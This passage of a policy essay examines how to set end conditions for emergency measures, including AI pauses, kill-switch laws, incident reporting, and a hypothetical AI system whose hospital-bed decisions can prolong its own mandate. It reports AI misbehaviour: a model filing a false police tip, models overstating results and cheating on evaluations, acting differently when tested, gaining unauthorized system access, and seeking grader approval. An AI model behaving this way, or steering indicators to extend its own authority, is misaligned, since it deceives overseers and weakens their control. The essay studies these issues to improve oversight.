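Their next option is to set minimum shares of compute, for instance 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. Few would want to give away methods for building stronger models, so auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research. The government would adjust the shares based on measured capabilities. The policy has no end date, and it faces the thermostat problem, in which the government can't tell from a slowdown in measured progress alone whether the limits are still needed.

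Alternatively, companies could wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. A model's age is easy to check and doesn't depend on test scores. Lifland and colleagues add that the wait would delay when AI systems could sabotage research or shape their successors to suit themselves.

Ideally, the researchers would limit risk itself, for example to less than 1% existential risk per month, and enforce the limit through independent assessors. A company could advance whenever it had a strong case that doing so was safe. But nobody can observe existential risk directly, so the estimate would be the assessors' opinion, and the researchers accept that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse this approach. The period also matters, because a risk of 1% a month compounds to about 11% over a year.

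Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also proposed a waiting period in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for legislation to slow it down. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. The Straits Times reported that he recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic itself is adopting 14 days as an experiment. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, where he assumed for the sake of argument that it takes six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level.

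The table shows the effect the three waiting periods could have over six generations. It assumes that a model's usefulness for AI research doubles every four months, an illustrative figure, and that no work on a new generation can proceed during the wait. Since companies could continue with older models, the real delay would be shorter.

| Waiting period | How much less useful the permitted model is than the newest | Longest possible delay over six generations |
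|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic) | 8% | 12 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days (Amodei's proposal) | 29% to 40% | 12 to 18 months |
| 9 months (AI Futures Project) | 79% | 4.5 years |

A waiting period, like a backstop date, ends on schedule whatever the new model is like, so disputes will be about when it starts. Anthropic's rule applies to each model that "advances the frontier", and the company decides which ones do. It could also release many small updates, none of which seems important enough to count. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, safety and security teams may use the new model immediately. Some of their work could also make later models more capable.

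Amodei's outline includes a second kind of limit, capability thresholds, which Parekh summarizes as blocking the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security. These resemble the paired thresholds that Stelling and colleagues recommend. The end condition is sensible, since a company could resume once its safeguards caught up, but it is difficult to define what counts as a matching gain.

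Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a company can slow down without waiting for its competitors. But Anthropic controls the rule for ending the delay, judges its own progress and gains commercially if the delay ends, so outsiders will learn little from a decision to start training in January unless Anthropic publishes what it was trying to achieve.

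### Emergency shutdown powers

California's proposals of November 18 would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. They would also require independent testing and wider reporting of incidents. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes the recommendations but gives no condition for restarting a model or lifting the cap. The decision to start a shutdown would also depend on officials' judgement, since they could shut down systems "they deem dangerous", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The recommendations still need legislation, so the state has time to add an end condition. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according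 to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The opening summary of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) names these officials but gives no condition for lifting the order.

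Critics have concentrated on how such powers would start. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) argues that it remains unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. This uncertainty also affects how a shutdown ends, because a company can't show that the danger has passed if the law doesn't specify which danger justifies a shutdown.

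According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine new models before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Conner considers the result a licensing system in practice.

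The government apparently published no end condition for the withdrawal. The framework was still unpublished in October, when Conner wrote that even which models it covered was an open question. The 19 days could have ended because Anthropic added safeguards, officials decided the danger was smaller than they had thought, or the two sides reached a compromise. Some details may be too sensitive to publish, since a list of dangerous abilities can help attackers. But the government could have described the type of evidence it required without revealing the tests. Without that description, other companies could not learn what they would have to do in the same position, and the public could not judge whether the models came back too early or too late.

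### Who has to report AI incidents

An end condition could also use an incident count, such as no serious incidents for a year. California and the EU require developers to report incidents but define them differently.

| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
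| To whom | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What they report | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
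| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Without undue delay; between 2 and 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |

California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The 24-hour report goes to an authority that can respond to the danger, such as the police. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders will mostly depend on the anonymized annual summary that the Office of Emergency Services must publish from 2027. That summary will cover whatever incidents the companies have detected and classified as critical.

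### The false police tip

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, which the police called "unacceptable", according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026). The company disclosed it along with other cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use.

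The tip probably met neither definition in the table. It injured nobody, disrupted nothing important and deceived the police rather than the developer. A regulator who relied on the mandatory reports could have recorded no incidents while a model was interfering with a murder inquiry. Even if the tip had met California's definition, the two months alone would not have broken the 15-day deadline, which starts when the developer discovers an incident.

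Slow detection also makes the most recent incident counts too low. Suppose a company's models cause ten incidents every month and each takes two months to discover. At the end of a quarter, the company knows of only ten of that quarter's 30 incidents, but it knows of all 30 from the previous quarter. The count appears to have fallen by two-thirds although the incident rate hasn't changed. A data cut-off would help, as with COVID-19 cases, but it would have to be at least two months if this delay is typical.

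### Why a falling count is ambiguous

As with crimes and infections, a company that looks less closely for incidents will count fewer of them. A closer search can also raise the count. During its training delay, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the searching, according to Parekh. Most of these issues had probably existed before anyone looked for them, and fixing them made the systems safer, even though the number looks alarming.

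Emergency measures can also lower the incident count. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after discovering the unintended actions. A model without internet access can't send a false tip to the police. If such incidents now stop, the company won't know whether later models behave better or merely lack the opportunity. Restoring access because the count had fallen would repeat the mistake of lifting a lockdown because cases fell while it was in force.

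Incident counts also depend on how much AI is used. If incidents per million tasks fall by half while companies triple the number of tasks they give to AI agents, total incidents rise by 50%. The models would have become safer as measured by the rate, but the public would face more harm as measured by the count. If California widens its reporting rules as the governor's advisers recommend, the count will also rise on the day the new definition takes effect.

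For the most serious incidents, chance alone makes a low count weak evidence. If a type of incident really occurs twice a year on average, and the incidents are independent, the probability of a year with none is:

P(0) = e^(−2) ≈ 0.14

If incidents occurred at random and averaged two a year, a rule that ended an emergency measure after one year without an incident would end it by luck about one time in seven. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a year and a half without an incident. If companies detected only half of the incidents, it would require three years, by which time they would have replaced the models the count covered.

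## Indicators that a delegated AI system influences

A delegated AI system is one that is given decisions or tasks for as long as an emergency lasts. A government could, for example, have it assign hospital beds, send out inspectors or compile the daily figures. If the system's mandate ends when an indicator reaches a threshold, and its work affects that indicator, the system partly determines how long its mandate lasts.

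In an invented example of how this can happen, a region has ten hospitals with 100 staffed beds each. During a severe influenza season, its health authority lets an AI system decide which patients to admit, where to send them and when to discharge them. The system's mandate ends once occupancy has stayed below 85% for 14 days, and the hospitals' own bed managers then take over again.

The system can affect the occupancy reading in four ways, each of which can end the mandate too early or prolong it.

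| What the system does | How this could end the mandate too early | How this could prolong it |
|---|---|---|
| Admits and discharges patients | It sends people home too soon | It fills every free bed from the waiting list |
| Decides where staff check the beds | Nobody records patients on trolleys in unvisited hospitals | Departed patients stay on the books in unvisited hospitals |
| Writes and classifies the reports | It leaves out patients who are waiting to go home | It counts beds that need cleaning as occupied |
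| Takes tests whose results adjust the reading | It lowers occupancy less in the test than in real hospitals | It lowers occupancy more in the test than in real hospitals |

None of this requires the system to have a goal concerning its mandate, or even any information about it.

### Admissions and discharges

The number of patients in hospital depends on how many arrive and how long they stay. When both are steady:

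patients = admissions per day × average stay in days

Suppose the hospitals admit 100 people a day who stay 8.8 days on average. They have 880 patients, an occupancy of 88%. If the system shortens the average stay to 8.4 days, occupancy drops to 84% and the mandate ends two weeks later. This is a real improvement if the system found places in care homes faster. But if it sent people home before they were well, some will come back. If five patients a day return about a month later, admissions rise to 105 a day and occupancy goes back to 88%. By then the mandate has ended, and the bed managers have to deal with the returning patients.

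The system could also keep occupancy high by doing its job well. Suppose the authority tells it to treat as many people as possible. When influenza admissions fall, it fills the free beds with patients whose operations the hospitals had postponed. At 104 admissions a day and an average stay of 8.4 days, occupancy is 87%. Patients benefit, but the mandate continues after the influenza has gone, because the occupancy figure includes patients with any condition.

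### Deciding where to look

Suppose the hospitals' records list a bed as occupied until a staff member confirms that the patient has left, and the system decides which hospitals the checkers visit. In reality, 840 beds are occupied. If the checkers don't visit three hospitals, and each still lists five departed patients, the records show 855 occupied beds, or 85.5%, and the mandate continues.

A system that learns from what the checkers find can make such gaps worse. Ensign and Friedler (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved this for software that uses records of discovered crime to decide where to send patrols. Their model works like an urn that contains red balls for district A and blue balls for district B. Each day the software draws a ball at random, sends a patrol to that district and puts the ball back. If the patrol discovers a crime, the software adds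 another ball of the same colour. Let r be the share of red balls, and let λA and λB be the chances that a patrol discovers a crime in each district. On any day, the chance of adding a ball is:

red: r · λA

blue: (1 − r) · λB

Suppose crime is equally common in both districts but the urn starts with six red balls and four blue ones. Patrols will discover about 50% more crime in district A, because they go there 50% more often. The data seem to confirm the original imbalance, and the share of patrols has no tendency to return to half. If crime is even slightly more common in A, nearly all patrols go there in the long run. This happens with discovery chances of 10% and 8%, for example, although a fair split would send only 56% of patrols to A.

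The correction changes the data the software receives and leaves the software alone. After each discovery, the operator draws a second ball and adds the new one only if the two drawn balls have different colours. The chances become:

red: r · (1 − r) · λA

blue: (1 − r) · r · λB

The terms in r are now the same on both lines, so the urn gains red and blue balls in the ratio of λA to λB, and the share of red settles at 56%. The software uses a smaller share of the discoveries from a district that is patrolled more often. If 90% of patrols go to A, it uses only 10% of the discoveries there but 90% of those in B. It therefore discards most of its data from the district with the most patrols.

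Residents' crime reports don't depend on where patrols go. Ensign and Friedler found that these reports weaken the feedback loop but can't remove it without a correction.

Each time checkers find a departed patient still on a hospital's records, the system would become more likely to send checkers back to that hospital, while outdated records pile up elsewhere and keep the occupancy reading high. This feedback loop would probably be weaker than the one in the policing model, because checkers have less to find at a hospital once they have corrected its records. The policing model assumes that the chance of a discovery never changes.

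### Writing and classifying the reports

A delegated system that compiles the figures also controls how events are classified, as Washington's police commanders did. Suppose 870 of 1,000 hospital beds are occupied, 30 of them by patients who are well enough to leave but are waiting for transport. If the system classifies those patients as discharged, reported occupancy is 84% instead of 87%. There is a case for either classification, because the patients no longer need hospital care but nobody else can use their beds.

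People make the same choices, but the bed managers at ten hospitals are unlikely to make them all in the same direction. If each hospital's count is typically off by three patients and the errors are independent, the regional total is typically off by about nine or ten patients, or one percentage point of occupancy. If one system makes the same three-patient error in every hospital, the total is off by 30 patients, or three points.

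There is some evidence that AI systems describe their own work too favourably. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had published in a recent paper the models had never seen. The models ran their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results.

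The experiment had one target technique and few models, so it can't show how often such overstatement happens in other work. A bed count also leaves less room for interpretation than a research result. The finding matters more if the authority asks the system for a written assessment of whether the crisis is over. The system could strengthen the case for ending the mandate by overstating how well it has controlled admissions, or the case for keeping it by claiming that only its allocations are keeping the hospitals going.

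### Tests of the system itself

Occupancy may be low only because the system is keeping it low, the same confounding problem that pandemic restrictions had. The authority might try to correct for this by testing the system in a simulated hospital. Suppose real occupancy is 82%, and in the simulation the system's decisions lower occupancy by six points compared with the bed managers' usual decisions. The authority adds the six points back to get 88% and keeps the mandate in force.

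The corrected reading now depends on whether the system behaves the same in the simulation as in the hospitals. If it discharges patients more cautiously in the simulation, and so lowers occupancy there by only two points, the corrected reading is 84%. The authority then ends the mandate, and occupancy climbs to 88%. If the system performs better in the simulation than in the hospitals, the authority may keep the mandate even though the bed managers could cope without the system.

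Evaluators already have trouble interpreting such tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks before its release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts. For example, if a model solves 60 of 100 tasks properly and cheats on 20, its score is 60% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 75% if the evaluator drops those tasks, and 80% if the evaluator doesn't notice the cheating.

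Models can also suspect that they are in a test. When the UK AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one test (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). This figure doesn't show whether the model acted differently as a result, or how often it would raise the question in real use. A model that raised it just as often in a working hospital would not be distinguishing tests from real use.

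Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator examined the model's internal states in each audit transcript, and a judge then scored how far they were connected to its actions. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the score indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. An authority correcting an occupancy reading would need that estimate, because changes towards caution and towards boldness call for opposite adjustments.

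### When the score gives a reason to control the reading

In the examples so far, the system need not gain anything from a high or low reading. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a formal test for when an agent does gain from controlling a variable. It represents the agent's situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. The diagram contains the agent's decision D, its utility U (the score it maximizes), and other variables such as X.

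An instrumental control incentive is a reason to influence X as a means to a higher score. To find one, imagine that the decision could change X without changing anything else except through X. If this would change the expected score, the agent has the incentive. In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d:

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

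Here X_d is the value X would have had under d, and U(X_d) is the score with X set to that value and the decision unchanged. Both averages are conditional on what the agent has observed.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility:

D → X → U

In the hospital example, suppose the authority scores the system on patients' health over four weeks, but the mandate can end after two. Suppose also that the system assigns beds better than the managers who would replace it.

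| Choice in the first two weeks | Health score, weeks 1–2 | Health score, weeks 3–4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge promptly: occupancy is 84% and the managers take over | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Discharge slowly: occupancy is 86% and the system stays | 98 | 100 | 198 |

Slow discharges give the higher total, even though patients do slightly worse in the first two weeks. The definition compares this total with what slow discharges would give if the mandate ended as it would have under prompt ones. The total falls from 198 to 188, so the system has an incentive to control its mandate. Discharges affect occupancy, occupancy affects the mandate, and the mandate affects later health and the score. Although the objective does not include staying in charge, the incentive arises because the system does better than the managers and the score covers a period after the handover.

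A path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the managers were as good as the system, prompt discharges would score 200 and slow ones 198, and the system would gain nothing from a longer mandate. The system would score higher if fewer people caught influenza, but it has no instrumental control incentive on infections because its decisions don't affect them.

A different score can remove the incentive. Everitt and colleagues discuss a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks, which gives it an incentive to change users' opinions if that makes their clicks easier to predict. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer increases its reward. For the hospitals, the authority could score each discharge by that patient's expected recovery,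 using a model based on records from before the emergency. The score would then no longer depend on the length of the mandate. If the authority later retrained the model on data collected under the system, the mandate's length could affect the score again, which would be another case of performative prediction.

This analysis has limits, most of which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. It requires knowing what causes what, it can't compare the strength of two incentives, and it covers a single decision, though that can be the choice of a whole policy. It also leaves out side effects, so a system can still influence its mandate after the incentive to do so is removed. For example, a system that the authority scores only on the first two weeks has no incentive to control its mandate, but it will still end the mandate by discharging promptly.

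It also assumes that the system maximizes the score the authority wrote, but training can teach it to pursue something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

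Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied whether training with rewards teaches language models to please whoever grades them. This is hard to observe because a model that pleases its grader and one that does what its developers intended behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To separate the two, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents that led them to believe the grader wanted one thing and users or developers wanted another, then measured how often the models did what each party preferred. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one training run, which had not included safety training. Later versions did what the grader preferred more often than earlier ones.

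For the hospitals, this suggests that it matters who grades the system during training and what the grader can see. If officials rate it on its daily reports, more training may improve the reports without improving care. But o3 is an older model, and companies usually add safety training before release. The experiment also created a conflict between grader and developer that a careful authority would try to avoid.

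These results come from general-purpose language models. The authority might instead use a simple optimization program that writes no reports and can't recognize a test. Its decisions about admissions and discharges would still change occupancy, and a badly chosen score would still reward a longer mandate. The results would be more relevant if the authority used a language model, but the experiments were short. An AI system in a months-long public role might behave better because people can see the consequences, or worse because it meets situations that nobody tested.

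### Would ordinary auditing be enough?

There is a good case that the authority doesn't need any of this theory, because hospitals already have auditors and it is easy to check whether a patient is in a bed. Suppose the system has recorded the 30 patients waiting for transport as discharged, so that 30 of the 160 beds it lists as free are still occupied. An auditor who visits 20 of those 160 beds at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one of these patients, without needing to understand how the system works or why it made the error. Random visits also remove much of the system's control over where people look.

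Recent incidents offer some support for this view. On July 28, 2026, ordinary network security monitoring at AISI detected suspicious outgoing data during a test of an AI agent. Staff found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real software project. They ended all test runs within an hour of the alert.

Large-scale searches are possible too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which the company ran after Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during security tests. An initial scan selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity.

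Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed the missing set in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. The larger review used Claude to check the conduct of Claude models, and Claude may overlook the same things as the models it checks.

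Auditors also need independence. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. A health authority could avoid such restrictions by writing the right to publish audits into its contract with the supplier.

Monitoring may become harder as AI systems improve. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and incident investigation were likely to change. They expected the foundations of all three to erode without effective intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. These findings concern monitors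 that read an agent's actions and written reasoning, so they don't imply that counting patients will become harder.

Ordinary audits are probably enough to catch false or slanted bed reports, as long as the auditors choose which beds to check. Audits are less useful when the AI system changes occupancy through real admissions and discharges, because every record may be accurate. Doctors could review a sample of discharges and track how many patients return, which would show whether the system sends people home too soon. But no audit of past records can show what occupancy would be if the bed managers took over from the system.

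### Dependence on the system

The longer the system runs the hospitals' beds, the less able the managers are to replace it. Some take other jobs, and those who stay get out of practice. Contact lists go out of date, and new staff never learn the old procedures. Switching the system off then raises occupancy, even if the original crisis is over.

Suppose that after six months, admissions have fallen to 95 a day. Occupancy depends on who manages the beds:

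| Who manages the beds | Average stay in days | Occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| The system | 8.4 | 80% |
| Bed managers with their original skills | 8.8 | 84% |
| Bed managers after six months without practice | 9.2 | 87% |

After the handover, occupancy rises from 80% to 87%, above the 85% threshold, and the authority may conclude that it still needs the system. But half of that rise comes from the managers' lost practice, so they could have met the threshold if they had kept their skills. A rebound after pandemic restrictions end usually shows that the virus is still a danger, whereas here the mandate caused part of the rebound.

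The managers might relearn the work. If that takes six weeks, occupancy will then fall below 85% again without the system. But an authority that judges the handover after two weeks will see only the bad results and may put the system back in charge. The managers then lose more practice, and the next handover goes worse. Each failed handover looks like further evidence that the hospitals need the system, although the system hasn't improved and there may be no more influenza than before.

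Procedures can lapse in the same way without any AI, as the Washington police's checks on crime classifications did. A delegated system could cause a similar loss of skill in the hospitals, because managers who no longer assign beds also become worse at judging whether the system's discharges are sensible. The authority would then have fewer people who could run the hospitals without the system or tell whether it was running them well.

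## Designing end conditions that are harder to game

A hospital that reports its own free beds can influence the count, as can an AI system that compiles the figures its own mandate depends on. An outsider can take the measurements instead, but outsiders can acquire an interest in the result too. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Many paid less than the measurements should have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were only just below it.

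### Outside auditors and independent samples

Gujarat already had safeguards on paper. The regulator could strike off dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test stronger ones on 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half, they made four changes:

- The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
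- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of the work.
- An independent agency repeated 20% of the readings, chosen at random, without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

Auditors at these plants were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest cut it most. Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The repeat readings should be a strong deterrent, since an auditor who falsifies ten readings has only an 11% chance that none of them is repeated.

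This remedy addresses false reporting, but it requires a central fund and a second set of visits. It doesn't stop a rule owner from changing the definition. In an emergency, the repeat visits would also have to happen quickly. The agency in Gujarat usually returned within a couple of weeks, and by then a hospital ward would have mostly different patients.

An authority can measure infections without relying on clinics by testing a random sample of people, whether or not they feel ill. Queues of healthy people at a test site don't affect such a survey. If 1% of a country is infected, a survey of 10,000 people will find about 100 infections and put the true share between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. The method is too imprecise for a Danish parish of 5,000 people, where 25 infections would mean two or three in a sample of 500. The results may also be skewed if people who refuse to take part differ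 from those who agree.

Sewage samples cover almost everyone in a town, including people who would never take a test. But rain dilutes the samples, and people shed different amounts of virus with different variants, so sewage data show whether an epidemic is growing or shrinking better than they show its size. Neither sewage sampling nor testing shows what would happen if restrictions ended.

Independent measurement of AI companies is less developed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of assurance. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A government that lifted a halt today because of a favourable audit would still be relying partly on what the company chose to show. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent companies from shopping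 for a lenient auditor, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, for example after a company changes its model.

### Thresholds for figures that people can falsify

No audit catches everything, so a rule owner may have to set a threshold knowing that some reports will be false. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test when the tested party can falsify its result at a cost. Its main example is a car maker that programs its engines to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

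The same reasoning applies to a county that wants to reopen. Suppose reopening is safe at or below 50 cases per 100,000 and is worth $1 million to the county. If hiding each case per 100,000 costs the county $100,000 in effort and the risk of fines, it will not hide more than ten per 100,000.

| True rate | Published threshold of 50 | Published threshold of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Reopens honestly | Pays $500,000 to report 40, and reopens |
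| 52 | Pays $200,000 to report 50, and reopens | Would have to pay $1.2 million, so stays closed |
| 58 | Pays $800,000 to report 50, and reopens | Would have to pay $1.8 million, so stays closed |

With the stricter threshold, every safe county reopens and every unsafe one stays closed. In general, if a county gains G from reopening and loses k for each case it hides, the authority should tighten the threshold by G/k.

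The rule's drawback is that it depends on safe counties cheating. A county with a rate of 45 stays closed if its health officer is honest. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) points out that rules which make falsification pointless don't burden the people they test, and put honest and dishonest parties on an equal footing. An authority could make falsification pointless by easing restrictions gradually. If it eases them in 20 equal steps as the rate falls from 60 to 40, each step is worth $50,000, less than the cost of hiding a case. No county gains by cheating, but one at 45 is only three-quarters open and one at 55 is already a quarter open.

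Making the threshold stricter stops working when falsification is cheap. If hiding a case costs $12,500, a county with 60 cases will pay $750,000 to report none. The best rule in the theory then gives that county a 25% chance of reopening if it reports honestly, which is just enough to remove the incentive to cheat. Few governments could defend a lottery that reopens unsafe counties. If falsification costs nothing, the reports are useless unless the authority can detect it.

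The theory therefore supports using indicators that are hard to manipulate. In West Virginia, 80 healthy people taking a test every day for a week could have improved a county's colour. To lower hospital admissions artificially, someone would have to turn away sick people, which is harder to do and to hide, though far more harmful if it happens. The main drawback of using admissions is that they respond to infections weeks later.

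### Giving manipulable data less weight

An authority can also respond less strongly to a figure it doesn't fully trust. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show why, and by how much. In their model, η is the true quantity, γ is a party's skill at gaming, and β is the weight the authority gives to the reported figure x. The more weight the figure carries, the more each party inflates it:

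x = η + mβγ

Here m is how easy the figure is to manipulate. The authority's decision is βx plus a constant. In their worked example, m is 1, and η and γ both have a variance of 1 and are unrelated. The average squared error of the decision is then:

error = (1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the cost of ignoring real differences between parties, and the second is the cost of gaming.

| Weight β | How the authority chooses it | Error |
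|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the figure | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Commits to the best weight in advance | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Keeps re-estimating until the weight fits the data | 0.32 |
| 1 | Assumes that nobody will game the figure | 1.00 |

Trusting a region's reported figure completely is as bad as ignoring it. With the best weight on that figure, a region that reports ten points better than average gets credit for 5.9 points.

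Regions game less at a weight of 0.59, so their data become more reliable, and a statistician who analyses the data will recommend raising the weight to 0.74. If officials agree, gaming increases again, and further corrections bring the weight down to 0.68. The authority therefore has to fix the weight in advance and keep it there even when the data seem to justify a higher one.

The case for giving a reported figure less weight depends on some regions being better at gaming than others. If all regions inflated their figures equally, the authority could subtract the inflation. The argument also applies to decisions on a sliding scale, whereas a yes-or-no threshold gives the figure so much weight that a single case can decide whether the emergency ends. The authority can lower that weight by easing measures gradually or by adding other indicators.

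### Requiring several indicators to agree

California required two indicators to agree before it eased restrictions, while a Danish parish needed to satisfy only one of three. A rule between these two is useful. Suppose each of three indicators has a 13% chance of a falsely low reading during the crisis and a 90% chance of a low reading once it is over, and their errors are independent.

| Low readings required | Chance of ending wrongly | The same, if someone controls one indicator | Chance of ending when it should |
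|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 34% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Any two | 5% | 24% | 97% |
| All three | 0.2% | 2% | 73% |

Requiring two of three indicators to meet their thresholds adds little delay and gives reasonable protection against luck, but much less against a party that controls one of the indicators. Requiring all three is safer, but it often prolongs a measure that should have ended, and it lets anyone who wants the measure to continue block its end by keeping a single indicator high.

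The protection disappears if the indicators share a source, as two did in the German register of intensive care beds.

### Secret criteria and lotteries

An authority could also conceal which indicator will count. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study everything if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses when such uncertainty helps.

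Suppose a county has 100 staff hours to divide between testing and contact tracing, and the authority needs both. An hour adds one point to the testing score or 0.9 to the tracing score, but only the county knows which score is easier to raise. Under a public rule that averages the scores, spending every hour on testing earns 50 points and an even split earns 47.5, so the county neglects tracing. Now suppose the authority announces that it will toss a coin after the work is done to decide which score counts. Spending every hour on testing then earns either 100 points or none, while an even split earns 50 or 45. Each choice still earns the same number of points on average, but a county that dislikes gambling will split its hours.

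Ederer and colleagues found that some transparent rule is better than the lottery unless three conditions all hold. The tested party must know something the authority doesn't, it must dislike risk enough to hedge, and the authority must strongly need effort on both tasks. Their model concerns employees, whom an employer pays extra for bearing the risk, whereas a government doesn't compensate a restaurant owner for not knowing whether reopening will depend on cases or on hospital beds.

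This lottery also differs from secrecy, because everyone knows the possible criteria and the odds. California tried secrecy in the winter of 2020–21. A regional stay-at-home order took effect when less than 15% of intensive care capacity was free and ended when the four-week projection of free capacity rose above 15%. *It's a secret* (Thompson, 2021) reported that the state refused to publish important data behind the decision, on the grounds that its measurements were so complex that they might mislead the public.

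California released the projections on January 25, 2021, the day it lifted the remaining orders, according to the Associated Press' *California reveals data used to lift stay-at-home order*. Southern California had no free capacity under the state's weighted formula, but the state projected that it would have 33.3% in four weeks. Greater Sacramento still had only 9.9% free capacity about two weeks after its order ended. Officials did not explain how case and transmission rates affected the projections, so outsiders could not tell whether the forecasts were sound or merely convenient. Republicans accused the governor of deciding "on a whim".

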